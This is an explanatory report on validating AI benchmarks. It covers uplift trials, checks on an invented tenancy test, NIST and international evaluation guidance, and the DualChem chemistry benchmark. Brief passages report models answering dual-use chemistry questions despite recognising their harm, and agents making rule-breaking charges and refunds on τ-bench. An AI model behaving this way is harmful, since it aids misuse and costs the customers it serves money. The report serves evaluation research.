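Developers have since replaced the models in all three of these human studies. Hong and colleagues say that newer biology tools make fewer errors, and they warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The 5.2% figure may therefore not hold for current systems. But newer models also score higher, and researchers still need to find out what those scores predict.

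The reasons for a gap may stay relevant longer than its size. A more accurate model should help directly if novices failed because models gave them the wrong DNA sequences, but better written answers might help very little if they failed because they had never seen how to handle cells.

A related objection is that the trials tested users and interfaces as much as models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. More practice might help, although participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems with code quality.

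Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who used them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. People using a model can therefore do better or worse than the model does alone. This matters to a developer deciding whether to improve the model or the interface. It matters less to the housing office, because its tenants get bad advice whether the problem is the model or the interface.

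Some benchmarks use another model to play the user instead of recruiting people. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated shoppers with real people in four countries. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulations also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. An evaluator would need to check a simulated user against real ones before replacing a trial with it.

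### Tests that only rule a danger out

A biology benchmark may be meant to screen models rather than to forecast success in a laboratory. If a model can't answer questions about virology, it presumably can't guide a novice through the work, and an agency could clear it without running an eight-week trial. A high score would only mean that the agency should look more closely. On this view, the trial by Hong and colleagues was that closer look and doesn't discredit the biology tests, because some false alarms are acceptable if the tests miss few real dangers. In the invented screening example, a model that the test clears has a 1 in 82 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 10 before the test.

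This is a good defence of the tests, but it assumes that models with low scores give novices little help. That assumption also needs evidence, and trials that use only leading models can't provide it. The result on Humanity's Last Exam is a reason for caution, because novices and models together did better than the models' own low scores would suggest. A poor test harness could also hide an ability that a determined user would find.

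A screening test also becomes less useful as it flags more models. If every new model outscores the experts, the test will flag all of them, and the agency will have to examine as many models as it would without the test.

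## How an official body can validate a catalogued benchmark

An agency with a thousand benchmarks in its catalogue can start with the few that officials and buyers already rely on, because it can't run an eight-week laboratory trial for each one. It can do the cheap checks first, so that it can reject a test with a bad answer key before anybody pays for a pilot. Suppose an agency does this for the invented tenancy test, because several housing offices want to use it to choose chatbots. The results below are also invented.

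### Seven checks on the tenancy test

The agency first writes down the intended use and the construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. The offices want to shortlist chatbots for a pilot, and they would pay more for one only if it was right at least 5 percentage points more often. The lawyers called their test "legal reasoning", but every question supplies the facts and offers four outcomes. The agency therefore describes the construct as choosing the right outcome of a short tenancy dispute under the law on a given date. It also notes what the test leaves out, such as finding the current law and asking a tenant for missing facts.

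The agency next checks the questions and the answer key. Two tenancy lawyers who had no part in writing the test answer all 200 questions without seeing the key, and a third settles any disagreements. At ten minutes a question, the first two spend about 67 hours between them. The lawyers find 16 faulty questions. The agency corrects the key for six and removes the other ten, which have no single right answer, leaving 190.

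A benchmark with 10,000 items would need a random sample instead. If a share $e$ of the items is faulty, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains no faulty items is about $(1-e)^n$. For 300 items and a fault rate of 1%, this is 4.9%. If reviewers find no faults in 300 random items, the agency can therefore be about 95% confident that at most 1% of the benchmark is faulty.

The agency then estimates precision. A score of 80% on 190 questions has a margin of error of 5.7 points, but the offices will compare chatbots on the same questions, so the agency also works out how small a lead the test can reliably detect. If two models get different results on a share $d$ of the questions, that lead is roughly

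$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead. When models differ on 10% of the questions, the result is about 6 points. Detecting a 5-point lead with the same reliability would take about 310 questions. The lawyers can write 120 more, or the offices can accept that the test will often miss a lead they would pay for.

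The agency runs 30 models on the tenancy benchmark, on written tenancy questions that lawyers mark, and on a test of general reading comprehension. The benchmark scores correlate at 0.70 with the written answers and at 0.72 with reading comprehension. The benchmark may measure careful reading as much as law, so the agency removes "legal reasoning" from its catalogue entry.

The questions have been on the web for two years, so the lawyers write 100 new ones of similar difficulty to check whether models saw the originals in training. Most models do about equally well on both sets, but two do 15 points worse on the new set. A member of staff also reads 300 replies to check the scoring script and finds nine that gave the right answer in words but got no credit, so the agency changes the script.

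Comparing scores with outcomes is the most expensive check. The offices pilot ten chatbots, lawyers judge a sample of the advice, and the chatbots' test scores correlate at 0.5 with the share of advice judged sound. With only ten chatbots, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86, so the test might be useless or excellent. Even with 40 chatbots, the same correlation would leave an interval from 0.22 to 0.70. The agency records the result as inconclusive and asks offices to send in results from later pilots so it can combine them with these.

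Finally, the body schedules a review in one year or whenever Parliament changes the relevant law. It will stop recommending the test for choosing among leading models once the best one scores 94%. After that, a later model could lead by at most 6 points, which is about the smallest difference the test can reliably detect.

| Field | Entry before | Entry after |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Legal reasoning | Choosing the right outcome of short tenancy disputes when the facts are supplied |
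| Supported use | Blank | Shortlisting chatbots for a pilot, on limited evidence |
| Unsupported use | Blank | Estimating how often tenants will get bad advice |
| Items | 200 | 190, after six corrections and ten removals |
| Precision | Blank | ±5.7 points at a score of 80%; reliably detects leads of about 6 points |
| Agreement | Blank | 0.70 with written legal answers, 0.72 with reading comprehension |
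| Leaks | Blank | Questions are public; two named models do much worse on new ones |
| Outcomes | Blank | One pilot of ten chatbots, inconclusive |
| Status | Listed | Examined for shortlisting only; review in one year or at a top score of 94% |

The second entry makes the test look worse but is more useful to a buyer. It also shows that the procedure doesn't have to end in a pass or a fail.

### What the official guidance covers

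No official document sets out this whole procedure. The closest American one is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), released it on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Following the draft is voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March, and other institutes were still citing the January draft in July.

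NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It accepts that these benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and the draft includes a table showing which evaluations they suit and which need another method. In November 2026 the centre began to fill one of the gaps by asking for comments on a draft about uplift, meaning how much AI systems improve what people can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

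In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published its own guidance, *Best Practice*. It is the network's first such document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test other people's models, usually with benchmarks they did not create.

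| Check | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Network document |
|---|---|---|
| Use and construct | Practices on objectives and on selecting benchmarks | Covered in detail, including what the definition excludes |
| Items and keys | Partly, under debugging | Partly; inspect items "where possible" |
| Precision | A practice on statistical analysis | Repeated runs, margins of error and enough items |
| Agreement with other measures | No separate practice | Compare with similar tests, but not with unrelated ones |
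| Leaks and scorer faults | Contamination and debugging | Covered, including cheating and checks on AI judges |
| Outcomes | Realistic conditions are a design principle | Ask whether the test predicts outcomes, with little on how to find out |
| Review or retirement | No separate practice | Check for saturation when choosing a test |

Both documents are strongest on how to run a test and weakest on the two checks that would most often change a benchmark's name or use, which are agreement with other measures and comparison with outcomes. This is partly because they are written for evaluators who have a model to test soon and need to know how to configure the test. An agency that validates a benchmark once, for thousands of users, has time to ask whether the test is worth running.

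The NIST draft also covers reporting, with practices for sharing data and qualifying claims. The network doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of propensity, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. This excludes most tests of bias, although bias benchmarks are among those that agree least with one another.

Some of the network's advice needs adapting for small benchmarks. Evaluators often adjust instructions and settings until a model performs at its best, and the network rightly warns them not to do this on the items used for the reported score. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. On the repaired tenancy test, this would leave between 38 and 57 questions for scoring. With 50, the margin of error at a score of 80% would be about 11 points. The network calls the percentages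 a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An agency with a small test could tune on a handful of separate questions and keep nearly all of the originals for scoring.

The document also tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, which can reveal a badly configured model. But evaluators who look for mistakes only when the scores differ will miss mistakes they share with the developer, such as relying on the same lenient answer key.

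The network says it built on the NIST draft, so agreement between the two documents doesn't amount to two independent endorsements. NIST (2026) had reported in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. Parts of the advice may carry more weight in Europe than in the United States. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the network cites, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

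BetterBench, an older checklist from 2024 by researchers mostly at Stanford University, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices in design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance, and other researchers could not easily replicate their results. BetterBench covers maintenance more thoroughly than the official documents do. But it mainly examines how benchmarks were built and documented, so a well-maintained benchmark could do well on it without any evidence that its scores predict an outcome.

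An official body can instead help each organisation make its own test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American standards body, describes a second NIST draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for building customised assessments. This method would suit a housing office with its own cases and lawyers, but it would not help the office judge whether a rival supplier's published score of 82% means anything.

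### What commenters asked NIST to add

The Princeton researchers who commented on AI 800-2 praised its structure but wanted it to treat reliability as an objective alongside capability. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. In their tests, agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, yet failed when somebody reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

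They also asked NIST to say that an agent's safety can't be judged unless its transcripts, the full records of what it did, are released. In their own study, they used a language model to search transcripts for broken rules. On τ-bench, the customer-service test, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which a final accuracy score would not reveal.

These proposals would improve the check on precision, but running every item five times in each of three wordings takes 15 times as many runs as a single pass. That is affordable for multiple-choice questions but often not for agents. The researchers suggest that claims should depend on whether a person supervises the system, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone. An agency could use the same distinction to limit costs, requiring repeated, reworded runs only for tests used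 to support unsupervised use.

Eighteen civil-society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), made a different criticism. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes an attempt to use the draft to test whether language models that recommend houses steer buyers by race. NFHA concluded that the most consequential choices came at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later practice correctly and still never test for discrimination.

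The groups therefore asked NIST to add tests of disparate treatment and disparate impact for systems in areas such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means a system responds differently to identical requests from people of different races, sexes or other legally protected classes. Disparate impact means its results are worse for one of these classes even if it applies the same rule to every request. An evaluator could test the tenancy chatbots for disparate treatment by sending the same question under different tenants' names. Disparate impact would be harder to measure, because it depends on which tenants use the advice line and what happens to them afterwards.

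NFHA's experience also supports checking scorers by hand. In the raw data, its staff found invented details and broken prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that a company can withdraw the model used as an AI judge, so an agency needs a plan for replacing the judge and checking whether the new one scores differently.

In their letter, the groups repeatedly ask NIST to "require" such tests, which a purchasing rule could do but voluntary guidance cannot. They also ask NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm. Without such advice, a housing office could document that its chatbot discriminates and still keep using it.

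### Blind tests at NIST

NIST runs some tests itself. NIST (2026) sets out a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026. Outside organisations supply a private dataset and a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on unseen data. It then publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes all three tests as image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The road map has four phases, but the later ones have no dates because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and how many organisations take part. The programme doesn't help housing offices yet, though an office with a good set of closed cases could offer them as a dataset.

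Running the models on blind data mainly addresses leaks. NIST's *FAQs* page warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add, which may favour tasks with simple scoring.

NIST sells no models, so it has less reason than a developer to want any particular result. The weak point of its evaluations is that developers decide whether to enter. If ten companies each knew roughly how well their model would do and only the best four entered, the published average would be too high, and buyers would learn nothing about the other six. NIST can't correct for this with better statistics, but a public buyer could address it by accepting bids only from companies that had entered.

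### A chemistry test from a contractor

DualChem, which appeared in October 2026, divides the work differently. Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, developed it under a research agreement with NIST's centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as a synthesis method that works for both a medicine and a poison. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

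Scale then tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, which leaves room for models to improve. With 600 questions, the margin of error on each figure is about 4 points, so the test can separate strong models from average ones. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

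Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company also wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. Accuracy on chemistry questions doesn't measure this directly, and after the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, nobody should assume that a model with high accuracy would help novices. DualChem could still be a useful first screen, but its catalogue entry should describe the effect on novices as untested until somebody runs a trial.

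| | AI Technology Evaluation | DualChem |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | Data providers propose, NIST selects | The government |
| Who supplies the items | Data providers | Scale |
| Who scores the models | NIST | Scale, in the first round |
| Can developers see the items first? | No | No, according to Scale |
| Main threat to independence | Developers choose whether to enter | Scale sells evaluation services |

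Scale has a commercial interest in building these tests. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build them "over and over again" for the government. Scale has reason to make careful tests, since a bad one would damage its business, but little reason to report that a test it built has no predictive value. Meta, which develops its own models, also bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

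Scale's record also shows why someone else should check its work. It matched GSM1k to the original benchmark very carefully, but OpenAI later judged about 30% of the public tasks in Scale's SWE-bench Pro to be broken. NIST's centre could have a second group of chemists answer a random sample of the DualChem questions, and it could rerun a few of the models itself. Either check would make the results less dependent on Scale.

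### Records, access and money

Most of these checks need item-level data, and OpenEval argues that evaluators should have to release it. The NIST draft only asks evaluators to consider reporting item-level results as well as averages, and it treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

An evaluator can release a table showing which items each model got right or wrong, with code numbers in place of the items' text. This avoids publishing the items, which would ruin a secret test and, for some questions such as DualChem's, may be dangerous. Others can use the table to compare two models question by question, fit an item response model or notice a question that strong models miss and weak ones get right. Reviewers would still need the text to find out why, and could read it under a confidentiality agreement. An agency has no general power to compel disclosure, but it can refuse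 to mark an entry "examined" until the creator supplies the table.

An agency's access to models depends on their developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the centre test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testing these versions matters for validity as well as safety, because refusals can hide what a model knows, as they probably did on WMDP. But a company can decline to renew its agreement, so an agency that relies on developers' goodwill has a reason to soften its reports.

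The cost of validation varies widely. Running 30 models five times each on 190 multiple-choice questions is cheap because it produces only 28,500 short replies. If each model cost as much to run as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, testing 30 would cost between $570,000 and $780,000, not counting the work of checking items. Specialists are also scarce, since a lawyer or chemist who can spot a wrong answer key usually has better-paid work. The network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. An agency should choose based on how the benchmark is used. If it influences large contracts or the release of a dangerous model, its scores should be compared with outcomes. If researchers use it to track progress, checking its items and precision may be enough.

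An official body could start by validating the benchmarks that come up in federal AI purchases, which would make a short and practical list. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a March 2026 agreement under which NIST's centre will help the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The resulting pilots could also supply outcome data, if the agencies publish it.

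However, public bodies have their own interests. FedScoop reports that a draft purchasing clause would let the government assess AI systems for "unsolicited ideological content", and that nobody had explained how the evaluations would work or whether the public would see them. An official may skew a result to please a minister, just as a contractor may skew one to keep a client. Publishing the method before the test and the item-level results afterwards protects against both.

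### Leaving it to researchers and companies

Researchers and companies have already done much of this work without an official programme. Academics found the faults in CrowS-Pairs and compared 56 benchmarks. OpenAI paid engineers to audit SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI repaired its own FrontierMath. These groups know the subject and can move faster than a government. AI 800-2 was still a draft six months after its release, while ARC-AGI-3 had a near-perfect score about six months after its launch.

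Official approval could also do harm. Developers would train more intensively for an approved test than for others, and an agency might be slow to admit that a benchmark it had endorsed no longer worked. Its mistaken endorsement would carry more authority than a university group's.

Both points are good reasons for an agency not to issue seals of approval, but weaker reasons for it to stay out of validation altogether. Nearly half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave no evidence of validity, and academics seldom advance their careers by rechecking someone else's answer key. Companies audit the tests that matter to their own products, and may stop using a test when it no longer suits them. No researcher or company has a duty to examine the test that a housing office is about to rely on, or to tell the office that an audit exists.

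An agency can fill that gap without doing the science itself. It could choose benchmarks by how much depends on them, pay outside researchers to run the checks, and publish the data along with any objections from the benchmark's creator. The researchers should declare who else pays them, and none should work for a company whose models are in the comparison. Each finding would have a review date, and if nobody had repeated the checks by then, the entry would go back to "not examined".
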